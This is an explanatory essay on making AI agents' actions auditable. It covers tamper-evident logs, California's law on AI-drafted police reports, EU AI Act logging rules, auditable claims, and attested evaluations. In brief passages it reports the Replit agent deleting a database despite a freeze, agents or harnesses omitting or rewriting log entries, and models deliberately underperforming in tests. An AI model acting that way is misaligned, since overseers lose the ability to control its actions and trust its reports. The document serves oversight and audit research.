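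*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event and stores it separately. The hash chain and the Merkle tree cover only a short record that contains the time, the tool's name, a hash of the content and a few other details. The recorder derives a key for each batch from one master secret, then derives a key for each event from the batch key. The derivation is one-way, so someone with the key to one event can't work out the key to another.

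If an auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the operator hands over three keys. The auditor decrypts those events, checks that their content matches the hashes in the records, and follows the Merkle proofs up to the posted values. The other 997 stay encrypted. Times and tool names are not encrypted, so they can still reveal, for example, that an agent used a payment tool at two in the morning.

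This protection depends on cooperation. If a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read every event in that batch. Deleting someone's data is also difficult, because destroying the key to one event isn't enough. Anyone with the batch key can derive the event's key again, and anyone with the master secret can regenerate the batch key. The researchers do not claim that destroying keys would satisfy data protection law.

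Another approach is to keep the content out of the log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores their hashes instead. If the operator keeps the original data elsewhere, an investigator can check it against the log. Otherwise, if a database is deleted, the log might show when the agent used a database tool but not which command it sent. Hashing also doesn't fully protect private data. Although a hash can't be reversed directly, a computer can recover a phone number by hashing every possible number and looking for the match.

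When someone uses a legal right to have their data erased, Sharif's format replaces the record with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for the deletion. The next entry's hash no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the original record's hash, and checkers accept the mismatch. An operator could misuse this to remove an embarrassing record and call the removal a privacy request. The tombstone would at least show that a record had existed, when, and what type of action it described.

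### Competing formats

Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual document with no publication stream, so it was one person's proposal, which the IETF had not adopted. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless it is replaced first and, under its own terms, may be cited only as "work in progress".

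By Sharif's own account, the March format allowed an operator to write every record after the event. The operator could then record that a rule had blocked an action without showing that the rule existed beforehand. The August version requires an entry for a refusal to be written before the action would have run. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it requires the same for any action that changes something outside the agent. If such a system deleted a database, it would leave one entry for the permission and another for the result. The label "before" is still only a claim by whatever wrote the entry, unless an outside timestamp supports it.

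Sharif also distinguishes agents that write their own logs from agents whose actions a separate component records, and recommends the latter for all but the lowest levels of trust. Sharif argues in the draft that an independent component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That argument holds when the agent is faulty, but the operator may run both programs and may have a strong incentive to omit or alter records.

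When people run agents on their own computers, no company keeps a central log. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that these people have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what the agents did. Zhang's prototype, PunkGo, puts a small trusted program between the agents and the machine. The program records the agents' actions in a Merkle tree and can hold risky ones until a person approves them. For a log of 10,000 entries, each proof is 448 bytes, consisting of fourteen 32-byte hashes.

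PunkGo protects the log from the agents but not from anyone with administrator rights, who could stop the program, alter the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. The log may therefore convince the owner of what an agent did, but a bank or a court would have to consider whether the owner had rewritten it. Zhang expects future versions to need protected hardware and hashes stored elsewhere.

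| | Sharif's draft | *Agent Flight Recorder* | PunkGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it links entries | Hash chain | Hash chain and Merkle tree | Merkle tree |
| What it keeps of the content | Hashes only | Encrypted content, stored separately | The action's details and a hash of them |
| Evidence held outside | Timestamp, recommended at higher trust levels | Hashes on a public blockchain | None yet |
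| Status | Individual draft | Research prototype | Independent researcher's prototype |

The formats also differ in how they turn an event into bytes before hashing it. Every program has to do this the same way, or unaltered copies of the same event will produce different hashes. Sharif uses a strict version of JSON, a common text format. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a binary format because its designers consider JSON prone to inconsistencies, for example in how programs write decimal numbers. If one company's agent passes a task to another's, an investigator may need to follow the task through both logs, which will be harder if the companies use different formats.

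### What is on the market

Most tools that businesses use to trace their agents are for debugging. *Agent Flight Recorder* says that such tools, including LangSmith, Langfuse and OpenTelemetry, assume that the operator cooperates and can change the log. Microsoft Purview keeps audit logs of interactions with the company's Copilot assistants, but the paper does not describe these logs as tamper-evident.

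The paper gives one exception, Amazon's CloudTrail, which publishes linked hashes of its log files so that customers can detect changes. CloudTrail logs general activity in Amazon's cloud, so it can cover an agent's use of Amazon's services but not what the agent does elsewhere. It also requires trust in Amazon, which is reasonable unless Amazon is a party to the dispute. The paper discusses these products in only a few sentences and includes no tests of them, so vendors may offer more than it mentions. A buyer could ask a vendor who holds the hashes and whether an outsider can check them.

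Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, checked a wider range of public material to see which safeguards each source clearly described. They covered 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these 63 sources, 37 described records of the agent's activity. Only six made clear at what point someone could step in before an action took effect, four described an independent check of the result, two explained how to recover from a mistake, and one explained how a user or an affected person could challenge what the agent had done.

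Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail, so the counts don't represent the whole industry, and companies may have safeguards they don't describe publicly. But the pattern fits the Replit case, in which Lemkin could ask the agent anything but couldn't enforce the freeze. Lemkin was at least the agent's user, unlike the passenger in Shi and DiFranzo's example, whose trip is cancelled by somebody else's booking agent. The operator may have a complete technical record of the cancellation, while the passenger has no reference number and nowhere to send a complaint.

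## Laws that require a record of what AI did

Unless a law requires a log, an operator can choose not to keep one. Axon, which sells body cameras to police forces, has an AI product that writes police reports, and the company decided not to keep the drafts. California now has a law about such reports, and the European Union has a much broader law that will require logs from many kinds of AI system.

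### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon's Draft One uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft a report from the speech recorded by an officer's body camera. It does not use the video. The draft contains bracketed gaps where officers can add what the microphone missed, though they can also delete the gaps. The officer is then meant to correct the text, sign a statement that they have reviewed it, and paste it into the police report.

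In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published an investigation of Axon's Draft One, based on public records from police agencies and Axon's manuals. It found that the product saved neither the first draft nor any later version, and that the draft disappeared once the officer closed the window.

Suppose an officer says "so you took the bag", and a man answers "yeah" just to show he is listening. The final report says he admitted taking it. A defence lawyer who plays the recording can argue that the report is wrong, but can't tell whether the officer or the software made the mistake. An officer's mistake may be limited to that officer, but the software may have made the same one in thousands of other reports.

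At a roundtable, an Axon product manager said drafts are not kept "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that an officer who writes a report in a word processor doesn't have to save every version either. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors. That seems right, because an officer can at least be questioned about their own earlier wording, which isn't possible with the software.

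Draft One kept some logs of when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. But an auditor who wanted to know how often a police force used the product might have had to open each officer's log separately. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their Draft One reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One".

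Axon had a better record of which police reports were written with AI than its customers did. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-written reports, an Axon employee first told the police that there was no filter for finding them. Axon then exported a list of the reports from its own internal tracking.

EFF opposes any use of AI to write police reports. Its conclusion that there is "no meaningful way to audit" Draft One is a little too strong, because Palm Beach could at least find its reports and compare them with any recordings it still had. But the finding about drafts doesn't depend on EFF's judgement, because Axon's product manager confirmed it.

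### What California requires

Senate Bill 524, by State Senator Jesse Arreguín, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote, lists the California Public Defenders Association as the bill's sponsor. Public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer, so they have an interest in knowing who wrote a report.

California's Penal Code section 13663 covers police reports that AI drafts from body-camera or car-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. Each police agency must have a policy that requires such a report to name every AI program used and to state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true.

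The agency must also keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the final report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The audit trail must identify who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

The disclosure lets people search for the reports, as it did in Palm Beach. The first draft would settle the argument about the bag, because the lawyer could see whether the admission was there before the officer edited the text. The audit trail points to the recording, an independent record of what people said. Few of the AI systems covered so far come with all three.

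The law only requires the agency to keep the first draft. If the officer discards that draft, asks for another and edits the new one, a sentence that the software added in the second draft would look like the officer's work. The required audit trail doesn't have to show how many drafts there were. Amendments in the Assembly had narrowed the audit trail requirement, according to the Legislature's analysis.

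A search for the disclosure will also miss any report where the officer used Draft One but left the disclosure out. A comparison with Axon's internal list might find those reports, but the law doesn't require that comparison.

Before the law passed, EFF warned that Axon's Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. Either Axon had to change the product or agencies had to find their own way to save the first draft. An outsider could test compliance by asking an agency how many reports carry the disclosure, how many first drafts it holds and how many reports are on Axon's list, then comparing the numbers. No such comparison appears to be public yet, so it is unclear how much practice has changed.

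EFF described a 2025 Utah bill that would require police to disclose when a report was AI-generated. A court could then treat the report with caution, but it wouldn't know which words the AI wrote. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI. That avoids the problem of working out who wrote what, as long as officers admit to using the software.

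### What the EU AI Act requires

California's legislators could name the exact document they wanted because they were regulating one kind of software. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers systems as different as insulin pumps and software that scores employees for promotion. Its logging rules apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification and decisions about workers. The second can include AI systems that are safety components of products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

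The central rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, is that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to monitor it after sale;
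- helping the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to monitor how it operates.

These purposes concern the safety of the system in general, and none of them is to settle an individual's complaint. A provider could therefore plausibly design a log that shows a rising error rate but not why a particular employee scored badly.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests a more useful log in its guide for companies. Its example log for promotion software records each candidate's profile, scores and assessors' comments, the final decision and the reasons for it, and the user behind every action. An employee passed over for promotion could learn a lot from that log, but the guide isn't binding.

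Article 12 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data, such as a face, that led to a match;
- the identities of the people who verified the result.

The last item supports another rule in the Act, which requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

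If a camera system scanned 50,000 faces in a railway station and reported ten matches, all of them wrong, the log would let an investigator find the ten faces and the people who approved the matches. But it wouldn't have to include the number of faces scanned, or whether the system had missed the person the police wanted. Leaving out the other faces protects the privacy of nearly everyone in the station. A count of them would reveal very little about any individual and would let the investigator calculate how often the system raised a false alarm.

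Both providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. An employee who learns nine months later that software helped to reject them may therefore find that the log has been deleted. California's approach is better here because the draft must be kept for as long as the report that somebody might dispute.

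### The delay and the missing standards

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The amendment didn't change the wording of the main logging articles, but some systems may be exempt from them for much longer. A provider that lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For example, a company could release employee-promotion software in November 2027 and keep selling it for years. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030,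 even if the design stays the same.

The Commission can also limit the logging rules for products where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

The legislators' main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Standards matter because Article 12 leaves so much unspecified. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

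Two logging standards are being developed. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* reported in June 2026 that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, was only at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months between publication and the first deadline.

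*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft European standard from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has sections on choosing which events to log, storing and protecting the logs, and each of the four biometric items. CEN and CENELEC warn that the text may still change.

### Who can change the records and who can see them

| Question | California's law on police reports | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
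| What must the record contain? | The AI's first draft, who used the AI, and which recordings it used | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, plus four items for remote biometric identification |
| Who keeps it? | The police agency | The provider and the deployer, each for the logs it controls |
| For how long? | As long as the final report | Usually at least six months |
| Must later changes be detectable? | No | Not under the logging articles |
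| Who may see it? | The section gives nobody a right of access | Authorities |
| What does the affected person get? | A disclosure in the report | An explanation of certain decisions, but not the log |

Neither law requires a hash chain, a signature or a checkpoint, and the EU's recorder rules for automated cars do not either. In California, the agency that keeps the first draft also employs the officer whose honesty may be in question. The agency could give the prosecutor a checkpoint by sending a hash of the first draft with the report.

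AESIA tells companies to protect their logs from "unwanted modification" and to record who opens them. It also suggests putting someone who doesn't develop or administer the system in charge of capturing the records. These precautions are weaker against tampering by the company itself, which appoints that person and controls the storage. The European standard could address this weakness by requiring checkpoints outside the company. If it requires only access controls, companies will be able to comply without producing logs that an outsider has reason to trust.

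To see the records, a defendant in California has to rely on the ordinary rules about what prosecutors must hand over. The disclosure helps, because a lawyer who reads it knows that a first draft should exist and can ask for it. Under the law, however, a draft is not an officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat the AI's wording as something the officer once said. This is fair to an officer who corrected a mistake. The provision also partly addresses Axon's worry about disclosure.

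In the EU, a competent authority can obtain logs from a provider by giving reasons for its request, according to the text of Article 21 of the AI Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Police who use biometric identification on recorded footage must document each use in the case file and show that record to regulators on request, though they can withhold sensitive operational details. A body that enforces equality law can also get documentation, but under the July amendment it must make its request through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale.

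*Article 86* gives the affected person a right to an explanation, but not to the system's log. The right applies if an Annex III system contributed to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. But the explanation comes from the party they are complaining about. A regulator could compare it with the log, while the affected person might obtain some of the log through the GDPR's right of access to personal data.

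The July amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so a company could argue that the right applies to nothing until December 2027. The duty to tell people that they are subject to such a system also starts only then.

### Cost, privacy and surveillance at work

The EU's legislators justified the delay partly by saying that companies would pay significantly more to comply before standards and national regulators were ready. That justifies postponing logging but doesn't justify abandoning it. Storage needn't be expensive, since *Agent Flight Recorder* used about half a kilobyte per event, and the first draft of a police report is short. The larger cost is probably the staff time needed to decide what to log, protect it and answer requests. A narrow law reduces the time spent deciding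 what to log, because the legislature has already decided.

Keeping drafts creates what Axon calls "disclosure headaches" because it gives lawyers more to argue about, and some of those arguments will be pointless. But if a draft shows that the software invented an admission, the defendant needs to be able to make that argument. Deleting the draft saves the police trouble by depriving the defendant of evidence.

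Privacy is a more serious objection. AESIA's example logs include workers' faces, candidates' promotion scores and patients' glucose levels. A thief or a curious manager could learn a lot from them. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep data, which may encourage companies to keep personal details they would otherwise have deleted.

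Under the Act, data protection law can override the minimum retention period. This protects people's privacy, but evidence they need may be deleted. It is often better to keep the record and restrict who can read it, for example by encrypting each event under its own key, as *Agent Flight Recorder* does.

Logs of AI systems also record what the people who work with them do. AESIA recommends identifying the user behind each action, partly to catch discriminatory conduct early, and the biometric rules require logs to name the people who verify a match. In California, a supervisor could compare first drafts with final reports to find officers who sign reports without reading them. Such checks are part of the purpose of these logs, because human review is of little use if nobody can tell whether it happened. But an employer could use the same log to rank staff by speed. The AI Act requires employers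 to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Its logging articles don't forbid using logs to rank staff, although data protection or employment law might.

Members of the public have even less say, although Draft One processes the voices of victims, witnesses and anyone else near the officer. California bars the vendor from selling or sharing information the police provide, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order, but lets it access the processed data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement". A burglary victim's statement could therefore help improve a commercial product. The legislature could remove that permission without affecting the first draft or the audit trail, since the agency keeps both.

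## Claims about AI that an outsider can check

A law can make a company keep logs, but the company's claims about its AI may still be too vague to test. If a firm advertises a "safe" agent without defining the word, even an auditor with every log can't tell what to check. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell who followed them. The researchers wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test with evidence and arguments.

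### Ten proposals from 2020

| Kind | What Brundage and colleagues proposed |
|---|---|
| Institutional | Audits by third parties; exercises in which a "red team" attacks a system to find its flaws; payments to outsiders who find bias or safety problems; shared records of AI incidents |
| Software | Audit trails; research into how models reach their outputs; tools for using private data in AI without exposing it |
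| Hardware | Security features for AI chips; precise accounts of the computing power a project used; public funding for academics' computing power, so that they can test companies' claims |

They used "audit trail" to mean a traceable log of a system's operation, and perhaps also of its design and testing. Aircraft flight recorders were one of their models. They asked standards bodies to set requirements for safety-critical AI and to publish them free of charge. The EU AI Act will require automatic logs, but the standards that would specify the details are late. Zhao, whose October 2026 work is on which records can settle a claim about an AI agent, could not read either of the two logging standards in preparation.

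The hardware proposal has progressed further. In 2020, trusted execution environments existed for ordinary processors but not for the specialised chips that increasingly ran AI, and Brundage and colleagues asked industry and academia to develop them for those chips. Nvidia has since built such environments into its Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small language model on one of these chips with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the model produced 943 tokens (word fragments) a second with protection and 971 without it, a loss of about 3%. With a single request the loss was 15%, but commercial services rarely handle one request at a time.

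Companies and researchers have tried several of the institutional proposals too. The AI Incident Database, which was a pilot in 2020, now has an entry on the Replit deletion. Apple pays outsiders who break into Private Cloud Compute, although that bounty covers security, not bias. Meta hired Trail of Bits to review WhatsApp's AI service. Brundage and colleagues left open who should pay for such audits, and the question is still being discussed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay, and on the alternatives.

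Brundage and colleagues also warned that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones that matter most to society. For example, the public cares whether an agent is safe, but an auditor can more easily find out whether somebody approved a particular email.

### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao's method starts with the claim and only then turns to the records. A claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies four things:

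- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict.

The firm has to set all four before anyone judges the claim. Otherwise it could look at its records first and then choose a policy version that those records satisfy. Zhao adapts this from professional assurance work, in which a practitioner asks, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

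In Zhao's constructed example, a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission that a signed-in person approves on a separate authorization server before the email goes out. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, so permission to send a contract to a lawyer doesn't cover a different document or recipient.

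Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of every delivery.

The rewritten claim covers less than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and one grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so nobody has to approve each email separately. A firm could pass this audit and keep advertising the original claim. Zhao recommends that firms keep the completed worksheet with the public claim, which would at least let a buyer see the difference.

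The audit can end in one of three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records capture every email in scope and that every email complied with the policy. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one email broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

### One claim and five states of evidence

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
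|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | Three logs that agree about one email | That email complied |
| C | A delivered email with a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no grant | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email with no grant in the surviving records, and a gap in the server's log | That email is undecidable |
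| E | A fourth email in the gateway's log that the agent's log lacks | That email is undecidable |

In state A, the settings show only what the agent could do. They allow it to email any address, and they include an approval step, but they don't show what it sent in March.

In state B, the authorization server logged at 10:02:11 on 4 March that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant. The agent logged an email under that grant three seconds later, and the gateway delivered it a second after that. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs. The auditor can conclude that this email complied, but still has to match every other delivery in March in the same way.

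The email in state C went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, and the gateway logged the delivery, but the authorization server has no grant for it. One such email contradicts a claim about every email, however many others complied and whatever records are missing elsewhere. The confirmation doesn't rescue the claim, because P-7 requires a grant and the agent's interface wrote the confirmation itself. (The user may still have wanted to send the email. The verdict is about the policy, not about anyone's intentions.)

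This verdict depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved a grant. In State D, the auditor also finds an email without a grant, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The grant may have been in the lost part, so the auditor cannot conclude that the email was a violation.

The firm is therefore better off in state D than in state C. If it had lost the log for 6 March instead, it would have avoided the contradiction. Zhao wants auditors to report a lost log as a failure in its own right, but leaves open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. Meanwhile, a customer could write into the contract that an undecidable verdict counts against the firm.

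State E is the discrepancy described earlier, in which the gateway logged a fourth email that the agent's sealed log lacked. The server has no grant for that email, but a person may have sent it from the agent's account, so the auditor can't yet call it a violation by the agent. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email would help determine whether the agent sent it.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

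Zhao proves that an auditor can't properly call such a claim supported unless the evidence meets three conditions. The proofs rest on a simple model:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave out actions, but it never logs an action that it didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records.
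- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A sound rule never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when it is true.

In one possible history, the agent sends two emails, both with grants, and logs both. In another, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of the log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same two entries in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

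Coverage by an independent record is necessary because no sound rule can ever return "supported" if the agent could always have committed one more violation without changing the independent records. A gateway that every external email must pass through removes this problem, because any extra email would appear in its log.

The approval must also be bound to the exact action. Suppose the gateway shows every email, but only the agent's log mentions the approvals, or the grants leave out the recipient. Then there is another possible history in which nobody approved one of those emails to that recipient, and the auditor would see exactly the same records. (The model forbids the audited party to invent actions, but not to invent approvals.)

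Finally, the auditor has to check that the record is complete, separately from checking that it hasn't been altered. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints would verify whether or not events were left out, so they can't change the verdict on a claim from "undecidable" to "supported".

A claim is easier to contradict than to support, because one confirmed violation is enough to contradict it, while supporting it requires records that would have revealed any violation. Even all three conditions together don't guarantee such records. For example, a mail gateway's log is of little use if the agent can reach another mail server.

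The proofs are short and follow from the assumptions, so a critic would have to attack the assumptions. The assumption that an action is never logged unless it happened is doubtful. A faulty agent might log an email that its mail program failed to send, and a "contradicted" verdict based only on that entry would be wrong. In state C the gateway confirms the delivery, so the example avoids this problem. Zhao has not yet tested the method, but describes how to test it by planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

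### A second record in practice

Dai and colleagues tested how much an independent record helps. They ran coding agents in a controlled environment where separate software kept a ledger outside the harness that runs the agent. The ledger contained every message between the harness and the AI model, every process that started and every file that changed. Scripts then compared the ledger with the harness's own record, classing anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite.

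For the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. They then altered 66 records, and the scripts detected 64 of the alterations. The scripts wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records as altered, but they found real gaps in 15 of them. All 15 came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that rejects some of the model's replies without recording the rejections.

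Careful reading was a poor way to detect alterations in another set of records. The best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. Yet most auditors of real agents would have to rely largely on reading, because none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

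An operator could also rewrite the ledger if it runs the machine that holds it. Dai and colleagues therefore checked the ledger against records outside the operator's control. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the strictest test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This check works only if the provider keeps such copies and will release them.

### An action that leaves no outside trace

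Suppose the firm in Zhao's example also claims that its agent never opened another client's files in March. Opening a file sends no email, so the gateway has no record of it. If the agent's log is the only record of which files it opened, the auditor can't call the claim supported, no matter how well the firm seals the log. The auditor could still call it contradicted if the log lists one of those files.

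It could change that by having the file server, which the agent doesn't control, log every file the agent opens. Or it could remove the agent's access to other clients' files. Zhao's proof applies only where a violation could have happened without changing the independent records, and an agent that can't open the files can't commit this violation. The auditor would then need evidence that the restriction was in force throughout March, which a copy of the settings from one afternoon doesn't provide.

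Even a careful second writer doesn't record everything. The output of a run's last command never goes back to the model, so for that command Dai and colleagues' ledger holds only a code that shows whether it succeeded. The harness can therefore change the text of the output in its own record without contradicting the ledger. The scripts missed two alterations, and one was of this kind.

### Attesting an evaluation

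Companies often support claims about a model with a test score. To check the score, an outside auditor needs to know that the test produced it and that the company tested the model it sells. But the company wants to keep the model secret, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret so that the company can't prepare the model for them.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues test an AI model inside a trusted execution environment, so that the model's provider and the auditor don't have to show each other their material.

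1. If the model is too large, the protected environment first makes a compressed version and signs a statement that this version came from the original.
2. The company and the auditor check the environment's attestation. The company then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The environment hashes everything it received, runs the test, and signs a statement that ties those hashes to the score. It publishes the statement in a transparency log.
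4. When a customer later uses the model, a protected environment checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

The last step makes the score useful to a customer because it links the tested model to the one that is answering. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same method to prove in court that the model driving the car had passed an audit.

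A prototype on Amazon's servers ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Protected processor | Same number of cores, unprotected | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
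| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The protection itself raised the cost by a factor of 2.2. The paper's abstract also gives a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure is for unprotected cores. By the prices in the table, the protected test cost about 48 times as much as on a graphics processor, mostly because it used ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five, and Cai and colleagues' loss of 3% suggests that it could be much lower.

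The compressed model also scored 7.5 points lower than the uncompressed one on the general-knowledge questions, though a shorter context may explain part of the gap. A signed statement that one model came from the other doesn't mean that one's score applies to the other, so a customer who uses the full model still lacks an attested score for it.

Chance also affects test scores. On a 500-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and three runs of the same compressed model on different server setups scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. A company that could rerun the test and keep the poor results out of the log could publish its highest score, and every signature on it would still be genuine. Zhao's rule of fixing the claim in advance would help if the claim also fixed the number of runs.

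All of this assumes the hardware is sound. Running the same test on several vendors' hardware would let people choose which attestation to trust, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking any one of the environments would then be enough to leak the model or the questions.

An attested score can be genuine but uninformative. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that attestation for an AI that assesses grant applications would not catch a badly trained model or a flawed scoring guide. Some models also deliberately underperform in tests, and attestation would certify their low scores.

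Zhao's example of an uninformative score comes from a benchmark for tools that look for agents with more permissions than their tasks need. One set of rules gets 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly more than the 0.601 from flagging every agent. On one of the benchmark's six data sources, a rule that looks only at the order of the listed items gets a perfect 1.000 because of how the data was built. Zhao advises buyers to ask for separate results for each source, next to the result of a trivial rule.

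### Checking which model answered

Many customers want to know whether they got the model they paid for. Brundage and colleagues mentioned in 2020 that a cloud service might save money by "running a less powerful model than advertised". *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to pass requests on to official models. It finds 17 of them in 187 academic papers. In a closer audit of three, some of the tested endpoints gave answers whose fingerprints suggest the service misrepresented its model.

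Cai and colleagues tried several ways of detecting from outside whether a service had substituted a different model, and most worked badly. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its compressed version did no better than chance. Asking the model its name reveals little about its size or compression, and a hidden instruction can make it give a false name. A statistical comparison of outputs lost its power when the service substituted the compressed model for only 20% of requests. Ordinary benchmarks also barely separate the versions. On one of them, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed version scored 77.8%. A dishonest service could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

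The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token are a much better fingerprint, but many services don't return them. The auditor also needs a copy of the model for comparison, so this method doesn't work for closed models.

An honest service can also look dishonest. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness in text generation switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect occasional model substitution without mistaking a provider's undocumented settings for fraud. It uses only the returned text, but the auditor still needs the model's weights (the numbers that define it). For closed models, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) relies on the reasoning summaries that some services show users.

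Attestation lets a customer check which model a service runs without guesswork, if the service cooperates and the customer trusts the chipmaker. A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in a chipmaker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without necessarily revealing them. With an answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produces that answer from that prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights. The proof system expresses the model's arithmetic as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose a provider that has cheated.

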